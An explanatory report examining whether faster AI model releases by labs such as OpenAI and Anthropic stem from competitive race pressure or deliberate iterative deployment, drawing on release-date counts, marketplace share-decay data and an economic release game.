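# Why AI Model Releases Come Faster: Race Pressure or Matured Deployment Practice

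## Release intervals and how much they have shortened

Companies release large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write, answer questions and, increasingly, operate software on their own, in successive versions. In 2024 OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each let three to four months pass between major versions. In 2026 each has launched something new roughly every month, and launches sometimes bunch together, as when Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models between September 1 and September 3, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a CNBC report.

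Observers disagree about why AI models are released faster. Some think competitors are pressuring one another to release sooner, while others think the industry has learned to ship small updates safely and often, as much of the software business did before it. It helps to establish first what has become faster and by how much, because the published figures differ by a factor of ten or more.

### How a model version comes about

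A model version is a fixed set of trained weights (the numbers that determine the model's behavior) that a developer releases on a given date under a given name. Developers start making one with pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and other data. This produces the base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use.

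Post-training covers everything after that. In fine-tuning, developers show the base model examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits its September 2026 flagship to years of work on both stages and on alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers intend. A smaller update can reuse an existing base model and change only the post-training. Developers usually present such an update as a point release, an improvement within a generation, like 4.1 after 4.

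The developer then tests the model. For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, OpenAI ran its full set of safety evaluations, had internal and external "red teams" try to make the model misbehave, added tests of its cybersecurity and biology skills, and collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to its *Introducing GPT-5.5*. The developer typically reports its tests, the risks and the safeguards in a system card on launch day.

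A model's launch can happen in steps. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release* reported that GPT-5.6 reached a limited group of customers about two months after GPT-5.5. General customers did not get it until July 9.

### What a release interval measures

The release interval is the number of days between one model version and the next from the same developer, and release cadence is its inverse, how often the developer releases. Neither measures how long a version took to make, because developers work on several versions at once. If each version takes *D* days from start to launch, and one launches every *T* days, then on average *D*/*T* versions are under way at any moment. A lab that needs 180 days per version can release monthly by keeping six in progress, and it can halve its interval by doubling that number, without reducing the time each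 version takes. Google, for example, began pretraining Gemini 4 in July 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), and then released Gemini 3.8 Flash on September 2.

It is also sometimes unclear what counts as one release. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) notes that Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, with different safety restrictions. It also reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on September 22, 2026, and three days later replaced it with a modified model under the same name. Counting by name gives two releases for Anthropic and one for Xiaomi, while counting by underlying model reverses those numbers.

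The measured interval between releases depends on which date counts as the release. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex launched in OpenAI's products on February 5, 2026, but arrived in the API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model) on February 24. GPT-5.4 followed on March 5, 28 days after the product launch and 9 days after the API release. Researchers who need a strict order sometimes use a third kind of date. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) ranks 23 versions by the dates in vendors' metadata, with a warning that these may not match the public announcements. A discrepancy of two or three weeks hardly mattered when intervals ran to four months, but it can now be most of the interval.

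### The main counts

The newsletter writer Segreto, in *The Release Clock* (2026), counted 67 flagship text and reasoning models from seven labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot) between March 14, 2023 and July 16, 2026. The count leaves out image, video and embedding models and treats a family of models launched on one day as one release. The average gap between releases across all seven labs fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in the first half of 2026, when the median was 7.

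Lists with broader criteria include far more models. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), a machine-generated report based on a public release tracker, lists 223 language models from ten labs going back to 2018. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, has the widest list. Its appendix has 338 rows for January 2025 to October 2026, or about one model every two days, because it includes every major open-weight release (a model whose weights anyone can download) as well as the frontier releases.

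| Count | What it includes | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto | Flagships, seven labs, average | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 (first half) |
| Keenable | All public language models, ten labs, average | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | about 4 (to July) |
| 新智元 | OpenAI and Anthropic together | 73 | – | – | 18 (to September) |

*Days between releases across all the labs in each count.*

Even for a single lab, the average and median gap between releases can differ widely. OpenAI's main releases of 2025 came 27, 46, 2, 113, 98 and 28 days apart, an average of 52 days and a median of 37. Most of the disagreement between the counts, though, comes from how each author defines a frontier model. The term generally means a model at or near the highest capability available when it is released, and "near" can be interpreted in many ways. Keenable used a very strict definition, counting only models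 that took the outright lead on one benchmark index. It found that the rolling gap fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026.

### Why industry-wide gaps mislead

Every figure in the table mixes several developers into one stream, and a stream speeds up when more developers join it. Releases per day add up. If lab *i* releases every *T<sub>i</sub>* days on average, the gap *T* in the combined stream follows from

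1/*T* = 1/*T*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*T*<sub>2</sub> + … + 1/*T<sub>n</sub>*

If four labs each release a model every 48 days, a new model comes out every 12 days on average. If four more labs enter at the same pace, the composition effect shortens the average gap to 6 days, even though no individual lab is releasing faster.

The average interval between flagship releases depends heavily on which developers are counted. By 新智元's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together released 14 flagships in the first 265 days of 2026, or one every 19 days. Ten Chinese developers released at least 28 more in the same period. Including them shortens the interval to six days, the figure 新智元 used in its headline.

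Figures for single labs avoid this problem. Segreto's average gap between releases at Anthropic fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026. At OpenAI it fell from 103 days to 52 and then 35. Segreto calls the industry-wide acceleration "largely a composition effect", which is right about the level, since no lab releases anything close to a flagship every eight days, but too strong about the trend. Applying the formula to those lab averages shows that OpenAI and Anthropic together released about every 55 days in 2024, every 27 in 2025 and every 16 in early 2026. In each period that is close to twice the seven-lab gap, so the two leaders supplied about half of the releases throughout, and their own pace rose as steeply as the industry's. New entrants can account for some of the other half.

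### Checking the figures against the developers' own dates

Segreto's figures come from a newsletter, but they mostly match the developers' own records. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list six launches in the first half of 2026: Opus 4.6 on February 5, Sonnet 4.6 on February 17, Opus 4.7 on April 16, Opus 4.8 on May 28, Fable 5 on June 9 and Sonnet 5 on June 30. The five gaps between them total 145 days, an average of 29. For 2025, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists seven main releases, from o3-mini on January 31 to GPT-5.2 on December 11. The average gap is about 52 days, which matches Segreto's figure.

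Segreto's 35-day figure for OpenAI in 2026 is harder to reproduce. GPT-5.3-Codex, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 are 51 days apart on average, almost the same as the 52 days for 2025. One list that gives 35 days also includes the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, released in January, and the chat model GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March. But the list that gives 52 days for 2025 leaves out similar variants, such as September's GPT-5-Codex, so the 35-day figure deserves the least weight of Segreto's lab figures for 2026.

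Segreto's interval for Anthropic is 29 days, but a stricter rule that counts only Opus 4.5 (November 24, 2025), Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 gives gaps of 73 and 70 days. 新智元 reports 46 days for Anthropic in the first half of the year. A reader could thus use the same launch calendar to describe Anthropic's early-2026 interval as one month, six weeks or ten weeks.

Averages taken within a calendar year leave out any interval that spans New Year. They therefore omit the 73 days between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the longest interval in the whole period. Including it in 2026 raises Anthropic's average for the first half of that year from 29 days to 36, still well below 55.

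### The position in late 2026

After Sonnet 5, Anthropic launched Opus 5 on July 24, Fable 5.1 on September 1, Opus 5.5 on September 22, Sonnet 5.5 on September 28 and Haiku 5.5 on October 7. Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Counting models released on the same day as one release, Anthropic has made twelve releases since February 5, an average of one every 25 days.

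But these launches belong to four product lines at different prices, and splitting them up gives a calmer picture.

| Claude line | Launches, August 2025 to November 2026 | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | Aug 5, Nov 24, Feb 5, Apr 16, May 28, Jul 24, Sep 22 | 111, 73, 70, 42, 57, 60 |
| Sonnet | Sep 29, Feb 17, Jun 30, Sep 28 | 141, 133, 90 |
| Haiku | Oct 15, Oct 7 | 357 |
| Fable | Jun 9, Sep 1, Nov 9 | 84, 69 |

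No single model line gets a monthly update. Adding lines also shortens the average interval between releases within a single company. Anthropic added the Fable line in June, and without it the 2026 average would be about 31 days instead of 25. But the interval between Opus releases is now roughly half what it was in the autumn of 2025, and the interval between Sonnet releases is about two thirds what it was, so the growing number of lines explains only part of the speedup.

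OpenAI's releases this year were less evenly spaced. The company followed GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22, GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, and GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26. It released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on November 17, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies OpenAI's notices. The number in each name marks the generation, and the Latin-style name marks the tier. Counting every tier, OpenAI released models every 19 days on average between September 3 and November 17, but 75 days passed between releases of its top tier, Astra.

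The release count also depends on how a company schedules its launches. One counting rule treats models from the same family as a single release if they launch on the same day. Under that rule, the three tiers of GPT-5.6 count as one release because they came out together in July, while the first three GPT-6 models count as two because they came out on two different days.

The average interval between OpenAI's main releases in all tiers fell from 52 days in 2025 to 36 over the whole of 2026, from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6.2. For only the strongest general model of the moment (GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 in 2025, with GPT-5.3-Codex standing in for its generation in 2026), the average fell from 72 days to 57. These reductions of a fifth to a third are considerably smaller than the previous year's, when the interval halved. In September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*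 (2026) remarked that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace.

The autumn figures may slightly overstate how quickly both companies release models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that everyone was iterating faster, but attributed part of the September rush to people returning from their summer holidays, IT之家 reports. A full year of release dates is therefore a more reliable measure than ten busy weeks.

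Outside the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, the evidence is mixed. Segreto found that Google's average gap between releases widened in 2026, and a June tally, SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), found acceleration only at the two leaders. However, releases in Google's cheaper Flash line appear to be speeding up. *Beyond Via* (2026), a study of AI-influenced wording in academic papers, dates Gemini 2.5 Flash to June 17, 2025 and Gemini 3 Flash to December 17. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) dates Gemini 3.5 Flash to May 19, 2026, and 3.8 Flash followed on September 2. Those gaps are 183, 153 and 106 days, and would be shorter if Google released any other Flash versions in between.

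DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, only 25 days after V3, but took 144 days to go from V3.2 to a preview of V4 in April 2026. Meta's record depends almost entirely on which models count as frontier models. Segreto counts no frontier release from Meta in the fifteen months after Llama 4 came out in April 2025, but excludes Muse Spark, Meta's newer series, which had reached version 1.3 by September 2026. If Muse Spark is included, Meta paused its frontier releases rather than stopping them.

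The shortening of release intervals is less widespread than headlines suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI release new versions at shorter intervals than they did in 2024. At Anthropic, the change is large under every reasonable rule for counting releases. At OpenAI, the change since 2025 is smaller and depends more on the rule used. Elsewhere, some product lines have sped up, but some developers have not. Researchers separately track whether each release brings as much new capability as before, using a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks.

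### Five explanations

Each of the following would shorten release intervals, so launch dates alone cannot pick one out. Several may be true at once.

- Competition: labs release sooner than they would if their rivals were slower or absent, and that extra haste is race pressure.
- Iterative deployment: developers choose to release successive, modestly stronger systems so that they and society can learn from each one.
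- Continuous post-training: the training that follows the base model now yields improvements so regularly that a developer often has a better version ready to ship.
- Cheaper updates: the marginal cost of an update has fallen, meaning what one more version costs to train, test and launch given what the developer already has.
- Version-naming inflation: developers give new numbers to changes that would once have shipped unnamed or waited for a larger release.

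## The case that competition sets the pace

One argument for race pressure is that a lab can lose customers between releases. A company that buys access to a model can compare it with the alternatives and move its work elsewhere. The version it uses never improves, because the weights stay the same, while newer models keep arriving. If customers leave within weeks, a lab that waits four months between releases will spend most of that time losing them. A simpler argument is that one lab's launch is soon followed by another's, but this is weak on its own because coincidence can produce the same pattern.

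### How quickly a version loses its customers

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures the speed of this loss using records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies buy access to models from almost every major developer. OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens (fragments of text) that each model reads and writes. The researchers rebuilt a weekly history from 437 archived copies of OpenRouter's pages and added prices and benchmark scores from the testing organization Artificial Analysis. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026.

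A version counted as frontier if its capability at launch put it in the top tenth of everything on sale that week. Measurement started four weeks after launch because customers need time to adopt a new model. From then on, the median frontier version lost half of its share of the marketplace's revenue in twelve weeks and three quarters in twenty. After a year it kept about 4 percent of its initial share. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is typical: it climbed to 18 percent of revenue but had less than 1 percent a year after launch. Over the period in the data, other developers released 74 versions of comparable or higher capability, and OpenAI released 19 successors.

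AI developers seldom use discounts to win back customers. The list price of a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, changes in fewer than 5 percent of the months it is on sale. Prices for a given level of capability have still fallen by about 71 percent a year, because each new version offers more for the money than the old ones. Labs compete mainly through new releases, which must be true for the race explanation to hold.

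A version must also earn most of its revenue early. Developers announce a version's retirement a median of 11 months after launch, and by then it has earned 88 percent of its lifetime revenue on the platform. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a frontier version with a training run of $100 million to $1 billion needs annualized revenue of about $0.3 billion to $3 billion within a month of launch to pay for that run. Few versions could do this alone, so labs build several from one base model and recover the investment across the whole series. Each further release brings in more revenue from work the lab has already paid for.

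### Who takes the lost share

A version can lose share to rivals or to its own successor, and only losses to rivals are evidence of competition. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much more attractive the whole market had become each week. They used versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices had not changed, because these offer customers the same thing every week. If the combined share of such versions falls by 3 percent, the alternatives must have become about 3 percent more attractive. The researchers then divided that improvement among the versions that had gained share.

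Newer versions from rivals took 84 percent of the share lost by the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, and newer versions from the same developer took 14 percent. Price changes by older versions accounted for almost none of the loss. The rivals' portion stays between 76 and 90 percent if the 26-week cutoff is moved anywhere between 12 and 45 weeks. It drops to 53 percent with a cutoff of a full year, but hardly any versions were that old in the early part of the data. With the 26-week cutoff, the rivals' portion is 68 percent if a frontier version means one in the top tenth of that week's new arrivals, instead of the top tenth of everything on sale.

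The estimate also depends on how loyal customers are. If they tend to stay with one developer when they upgrade, that developer's own successors take about a third of the lost share instead of a seventh. Rivals remain the larger cause, at 79 percent. (The two add up to more than 100 percent because the old version's own appeal rises slightly under this assumption.)

The effect is less clear in individual launches. A version's share fell by about 23 percent on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival model came out, and by about 21 percent in the rare four-week periods without such a launch. This small difference is only weak evidence against the effect, because a leading version faces a comparable new rival more than once every two weeks and customers take weeks to move, so the periods without a launch still include the delayed effects of earlier ones. However, the figure of four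 fifths depends on the accounting method, and nobody can confirm it by watching what happens after a single release.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet held more than 80 percent of the marketplace's paid revenue in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of Anthropic launching its successor. This was the clearest collapse in the data, but comparable rival models appeared in the same weeks, so Anthropic's own release was not the only possible cause.

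### A formula for the decline

Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict the decline from the way customers choose. In their model, each version has an attractiveness that rises with its capability, and its market share is its attractiveness divided by the total for everything on sale. An existing version's attractiveness stays constant while the alternatives improve, so the total grows and the version's share shrinks at this rate:

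decay = *θ* × (1 − *s*) × *g*

Here *θ* (theta) is the sensitivity of demand to capability, *s* is the version's market share, and *g* is the growth in capability of the models on offer. The middle term is there because a version does not compete with itself. If it holds 40 percent of the market, only the models with the other 60 percent are improving relative to it.

The researchers measure capability in standard deviations, which reflect how widely the models on sale differ. They estimate *θ* at 2.74 for the whole marketplace, which means that a one-standard-deviation advantage multiplies a version's share by about fifteen. The frontier advanced by roughly one standard deviation a year.

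Programming accounts for half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies by use. In this category, *θ* is 3.03 and capability grew by 1.04 units a year, or 0.02 a week. Multiplying *θ* by the weekly growth gives 0.061. A typical frontier version holds a few percent of programming traffic, so the middle term lowers the result only slightly, to 0.059. At that rate, a version should lose a little under 6 percent of its remaining share each week and half its share in about 12 weeks. The researchers measured a faster decay of 0.081, which halves the share in nine weeks.

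| Use | Sensitivity *θ* | Predicted weekly decay | Measured weekly decay | Measured half-life (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3.03 | 0.059 | 0.081 | 9 |
| Technology | 2.06 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 14 |
| Finance | 2.20 | 0.045 | 0.037 | 19 |
| Role-play | 2.23 | 0.038 | 0.024 | 29 |
| Translation | 1.83 | 0.032 | 0.000 | none |

*Five of the twelve uses that Zhang and colleagues tested.*

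The formula misses more than a quarter of the decay in the most important use. Part of the gap may be noise, since the estimate of *θ* and the measured decay both have sizable margins of error. Over all twelve uses the formula is right on average, and the researchers did not adjust it to fit. They estimated *θ* from which versions customers chose, then compared the prediction with how quickly shares fell. The formula fails completely for translation, where frontier versions kept their share for a year. Translation customers adopt new models slowly and apparently see little reason to replace one that already translates well.

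The formula also applies to a whole company. The three leading developers each had about 27 percent of the market in the last full quarter of the data. If one of them stopped releasing models, it would lose about 16 percent of its remaining share every month, or 87 percent of its starting share in a year. If all the closed developers stopped together, each would still lose about 41 percent in a year to open-weight models. The difference between the two yearly figures is a rough measure of the pressure closed developers put on one another. It may understate that pressure, because the second figure assumes that open-weight models would keep improving at the same rate without new closed models to learn from.

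Small differences in timing have large effects on a developer's share. By the same estimates, a developer that moves 0.3 units ahead of two equal rivals, about three and a half months of progress, raises its share from 27 percent to 46 percent. If it falls the same distance behind, its share drops to 14 percent. Because the gain is larger than the loss, a lab has a reason to try to overtake its rivals, not just keep up with them.

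### The release game

Releases also cost money, which gives a lab a reason to wait. Zhang and colleagues built a simple game between two identical firms to find out how often each would release. Every month has the same steps:

1. Each firm has a version on sale that is some number of months behind the best model it could release.
2. Both firms decide, at the same moment, whether to release or wait.
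3. A firm that releases pays a fixed cost and catches up with the frontier completely. A firm that waits falls one month further behind, since research advances at a constant rate whatever the two firms do.
4. Customers divide themselves between the two firms and an outside option, mainly open-weight models, according to the estimated demand. Each firm keeps 60 cents of every dollar of revenue as gross profit.

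The firms value profit a year away at 90 percent of profit today. Each one bases its decision only on how far behind the two current versions are. The researchers compute the best plan for one firm given the other's plan, then the reverse, and repeat until they reach an equilibrium, where neither firm would gain by changing its plan.

In the game, a firm has a reason to hurry. When both firms' versions are two months behind the frontier, each firm has about 38 percent of the market and the outside option has 23 percent. If one firm releases, its share rises to about 50 percent, while its rival's falls to 31 percent and the outside option's to 19 percent. The extra profit in the first month is about 0.6 percent of the market's annual revenue, so a release that costs that much pays for itself in about a month. The firm also keeps part of its advantage for as long as the rival waits.

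The researchers compared this competition with two alternatives. In one, the firms form a cartel and choose their releases to maximize joint profit. In the other, a welfare planner chooses both firms' releases and counts the benefit to customers as well as the profits.

| Cost of one release (% of the market's annual revenue) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1–3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.5–2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
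| Competing firms | 6 | 4 | 4 | no equilibrium | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Welfare planner | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

*Releases per firm per year in the game of Zhang and colleagues.*

Competing firms release more often than the cartel at every release cost for which the game has an equilibrium. At a cost of 0.4 percent, rivalry shortens each firm's release interval from three months to two. This effect is race pressure in the strict sense, because it would disappear if the rival stopped competing. The firms also release far less often when the cost of a release is high.

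Six releases a year is close to the recent pace of Anthropic's Opus line or OpenAI's strongest general models, but well below either company's pace across all tiers. Each firm in the game has only one product, so flagships are the fairer comparison.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, when a release costs between 1 and 3 percent, the calculation never reaches a stable result, because each firm keeps changing its plan in response to the other. The researchers put the real cost somewhere between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent, so this problem affects much of the realistic range. Second, the two firms never release in the same month, whereas four developers launched models within three days in September 2026. A game with two players and monthly turns can explain why labs release often, but it is not a good guide to their exact release dates.

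### Why the planner releases more often

A planner concerned with everyone's welfare would speed up a race because of who benefits from a new version.

In the example above, the releasing firm gained 12 percentage points of market share, about seven from its rival and the rest from the outside option. A competing firm counts all 12 points as a gain, but a cartel that owns both firms gains nothing from the seven taken from the rival, so it waits longer before paying for a release. Economists call this effect business stealing, and on its own it would make competing firms release too often.

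But the firm also ignores the benefit customers get from a more capable model when competition keeps the developer from charging its full value. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the profit a developer takes from its rivals is about 74 percent of this unpaid benefit. Because the ignored benefit is larger than the profit taken, competition produces too few releases by this standard. The result holds across the price sensitivities they consider plausible, although the margin varies. At a cost of 0.6 percent, if customers respond more strongly to price, the planner releases six times a year instead of twelve, compared with four for competing firms.

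The planner's calculation leaves out harm that releases cause to third parties, such as a cyberattack that a new model makes easier. The fixed cost covers the developer's own evaluation and safety work, but not this damage. The game also doesn't let a firm release sooner by testing less, although that is one of the main worries about a race.

The table lets us estimate how much harm would reverse the result. Harm to outsiders acts as an additional cost that the planner counts and the firms do not. A planner facing a cost of 4 percent releases four times a year, as often as competing firms facing 0.6 percent. So if each release caused average harm worth about 3.4 percent of the market's annual revenue, or $340 million in a market worth $10 billion a year, the planner would want no more releases than competition already produces. Most releases probably do much less damage, but one serious accident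 could do much more. The planner's preference for speed is a finding about the market for AI services and doesn't show whether the current pace is safe.

### The "code red" and the stock market

The best-known case of a lab reacting to a rival came in December 2025. Two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff and told them to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 28 days after GPT-5.1, compared with an average of 52 days between its releases that year.

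OpenAI told reporters that it had been working on GPT-5.2 for many months, and that the code red had helped focus resources but was not the reason for the launch date. The first claim is almost certainly true, since no lab can train and test a frontier model in ten days. But a rival's success can still persuade a company to launch a nearly finished model a few weeks early. Only OpenAI's schedule from before the memo would show whether that happened, so the episode is good evidence that OpenAI felt pressure but only weak evidence that it launched earlier as a result.

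Journalists have explained later releases in the same way. In *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, Goldman (2026) presented the short interval between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026, as a sign of how fiercely the labs were competing for business customers. She noted a growing perception that OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic in that market. But in the same sentence she mentioned a shift to continuous, incremental updates, which is a different explanation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admitted at the launch that people probably found it hard to tell so many releases apart.

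Investors may add to the pressure. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for public listings, with private valuations close to $1 trillion each, and a CNBC report retold by IT之家 says this is why they were competing so intensely. Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at Notre Dame quoted in the report, said that developers need to keep reminding customers that they are innovating at least as fast as everyone else. He also thought it was no coincidence that several labs had announced updates in the same week. Noah Faro of the financial software company Farsight said labs could know about one another's plans because they rent computing power from the same few suppliers, where shortages are visible, and because rumors travel quickly through the industry.

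Investors pay attention to launches. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) examines two Chinese models released eighteen months apart and finds that both releases coincided with share-price movements of almost the same overall size. DeepSeek R1 was famous for being cheap, whereas Kimi K3 offered no clear economic advantage over competing frontier models and mattered mainly because it gave customers one more credible supplier.

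Unlike the fear of losing customers, a stock-market motive would encourage launches that investors notice even when customers gain little from them, and it should be strongest just before a company raises money. The pattern across companies partly fits, since the two labs that were preparing to list are also the two whose releases have clearly sped up. But they also depend more directly than Google or Meta on selling access to models, so the fear of losing customers would produce the same pattern. And most of OpenAI's acceleration came in 2025, well before the September report. The motive plausibly added to the pressure in 2026, but nobody has yet separated its effect from that of ordinary competition.

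### How typical are OpenRouter's customers?

The economic case relies heavily on data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where switching is unusually easy because customers can change models by editing one string in their software. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the buyers they studied are the most sensitive to price and capability, and they expect large companies to switch more slowly.

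Data from Vercel, a web-hosting company whose gateway connects customers' software to many models, show similar behavior. In November 2026, *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reported Vercel's finding that models have a half-life of six weeks, with most traffic running on models less than two months old. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index*, which draws on seven months of traffic from more than 200,000 teams, found that users of open-weight models showed no loyalty to particular labs. High-volume customers used more than 30 models on average.

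Newcomers can rise quickly in such a market. The July edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM 5.2 became one of the most heavily used on the gateway within two weeks of its release. DeepSeek went from less than 1 percent of tokens in April to second place in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume cost per token falls*.

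These figures confirm that some customers switch fast, but Vercel's gateway attracts the same kind of buyer as OpenRouter, so they are weak evidence about other customers. Counting tokens also exaggerates the threat to the leading labs. Open-weight models handled 36 percent of the gateway's tokens in July but received less than 9 percent of the spending. In June, Anthropic handled 32 percent of the tokens and received 61 percent of the spending.

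The financial-markets paper argues that switching costs are substantial, since many users keep paying several times the price of an open-weight model. Spending on OpenRouter also suggests this. In late November 2026, open-weight models handled 78 percent of its tokens, yet closed models received nearly three quarters of the money, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Customers may have other reasons to pay more, such as better results on difficult work. But if switching were free and models were close substitutes, such large price differences should not last.

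Zhang and colleagues followed model use in 277 applications and found that a frontier version's share fell by about 5.5 percent a week within each application. The decline therefore reflects customers switching versions, not only the failure of companies that used the older ones. New frontier versions entered an application's ten most-used models a median of one week after appearing on the platform. Moving most of the work took longer because customers had to test the new version on their own tasks first.

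Their second reply is that people who use a developer's own products switch even faster, since the developer usually changes the default model on launch day. This is true, but it is weak support for the race explanation. When OpenAI replaces GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, the old version's traffic collapses because its users move to another OpenAI model, even if OpenAI hasn't lost any customers to a rival.

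Large companies are the harder case, and there is little evidence about them, but one example suggests that cautious customers are not always loyal. Goldman reports that the Bank of New York, which has over 220 uses for AI, tested GPT-5.5 before its launch while it also had early access to models from Anthropic and other rivals. A bank that is always testing several suppliers could move its business to whichever has the best recent model, even if the move takes months. Labs may also care most about the customers who are free to leave, because a new release can win or lose them.

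### Falling shares and steady revenue

A version's share of revenue can fall sharply while its revenue in dollars stays nearly the same. OpenRouter's paid revenue rose about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year. Zhang and colleagues found that the median version still on sale after that year earned only 8 percent less, in dollars, than it had shortly after launch, so a lab looking at its accounts might see no emergency.

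That figure overstates how well the older versions did. It excludes versions that developers withdrew within the year, which lost share faster. OpenRouter also grew much faster than the labs' businesses as a whole. If it had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, the median version's income would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

Even on OpenRouter, a lab with steady revenue can miss a much larger gain. A version that earned $1 million a month soon after launch would still earn about $920,000 a month near the end of its first year, but it would earn about $12 million a month if it had kept its share of the growing market. Rapid growth makes each point of market share more valuable, so it can strengthen the reason to release again. But it also removes the danger of immediate decline, which a lab might feel more sharply than a missed gain.

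That protection depends on continued growth. Total spending on OpenRouter grew more than eightfold between early January and late November 2026, but since early October weekly spending has not kept pace with token use. If revenue growth slows while rivals keep releasing, older versions will begin to lose revenue in absolute terms as well.

### From an incentive to an acceleration

A short commercial life gives labs a reason to release often, but that doesn't show they sped up for this reason. If cheaper training and testing led every lab to release more often, each version would face more new rivals and lose its share sooner. The twelve-week half-life is partly a result of frequent releases, so it cannot by itself prove that competition caused them.

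Competitive pressure can explain the change since 2024 only if it has increased, and the evidence on that is mixed. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the sensitivity of demand to capability was 3.19 before May 2025 and 2.56 afterward. The earlier figure is imprecise, but a fall would mean that a lab now loses less demand for being a given distance behind. The researchers suggest that traffic has concentrated on a few similar leading models. The title of an October 2026 article in The Information, *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*, suggests the same kind of shift.

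Other changes have pushed in the opposite direction. After May 2025, the outside option's share of the OpenRouter market fell from 27 to 15 percent, so the main developers competed more with one another. Under the researchers' pricing assumptions, the profit that a release takes from rivals rose from 64 to 79 percent of the benefit customers received beyond what they paid. A lab now loses less for each unit of capability it lacks, but more of what it gains from a release comes at the expense of direct competitors.

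## The case for deliberate iterative deployment

A lab might also release often because it believes this is the safer way to develop AI. OpenAI has defended its policy of iterative deployment on these grounds for years. If this policy is why releases come faster, the shorter intervals reflect caution more than haste.

### The policy as OpenAI states it

OpenAI first tried gradual release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. The company worried about misuse, so it published the smallest of four sizes in February and the largest nine months later. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to analyze risks and use its findings from the smaller models when deciding what to do with the larger ones.

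By 2022 OpenAI was selling access to its models through an API. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company reported that it had learned far more about safety from deployment than it could have from research alone. Misuse often differed from what the company had feared most.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) turned this experience into a strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. The company wanted to avoid "one shot to get it right" scenarios, in which people encounter a very powerful system without experience of weaker ones. It therefore planned to deploy successively stronger systems and adjust its approach through "a tight feedback loop". A copy of the text on the Alignment Forum, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, also argues for starting early because, if AGI arrives soon,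 less spare computing power will have built up for a developer to use all at once, so progress is more likely to be gradual.

Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) based the policy on a changed view of how AI progresses. OpenAI said it had once expected AGI to come in one sudden leap, which developers could only rehearse for by treating current, weak systems with exaggerated caution. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, where developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Under this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

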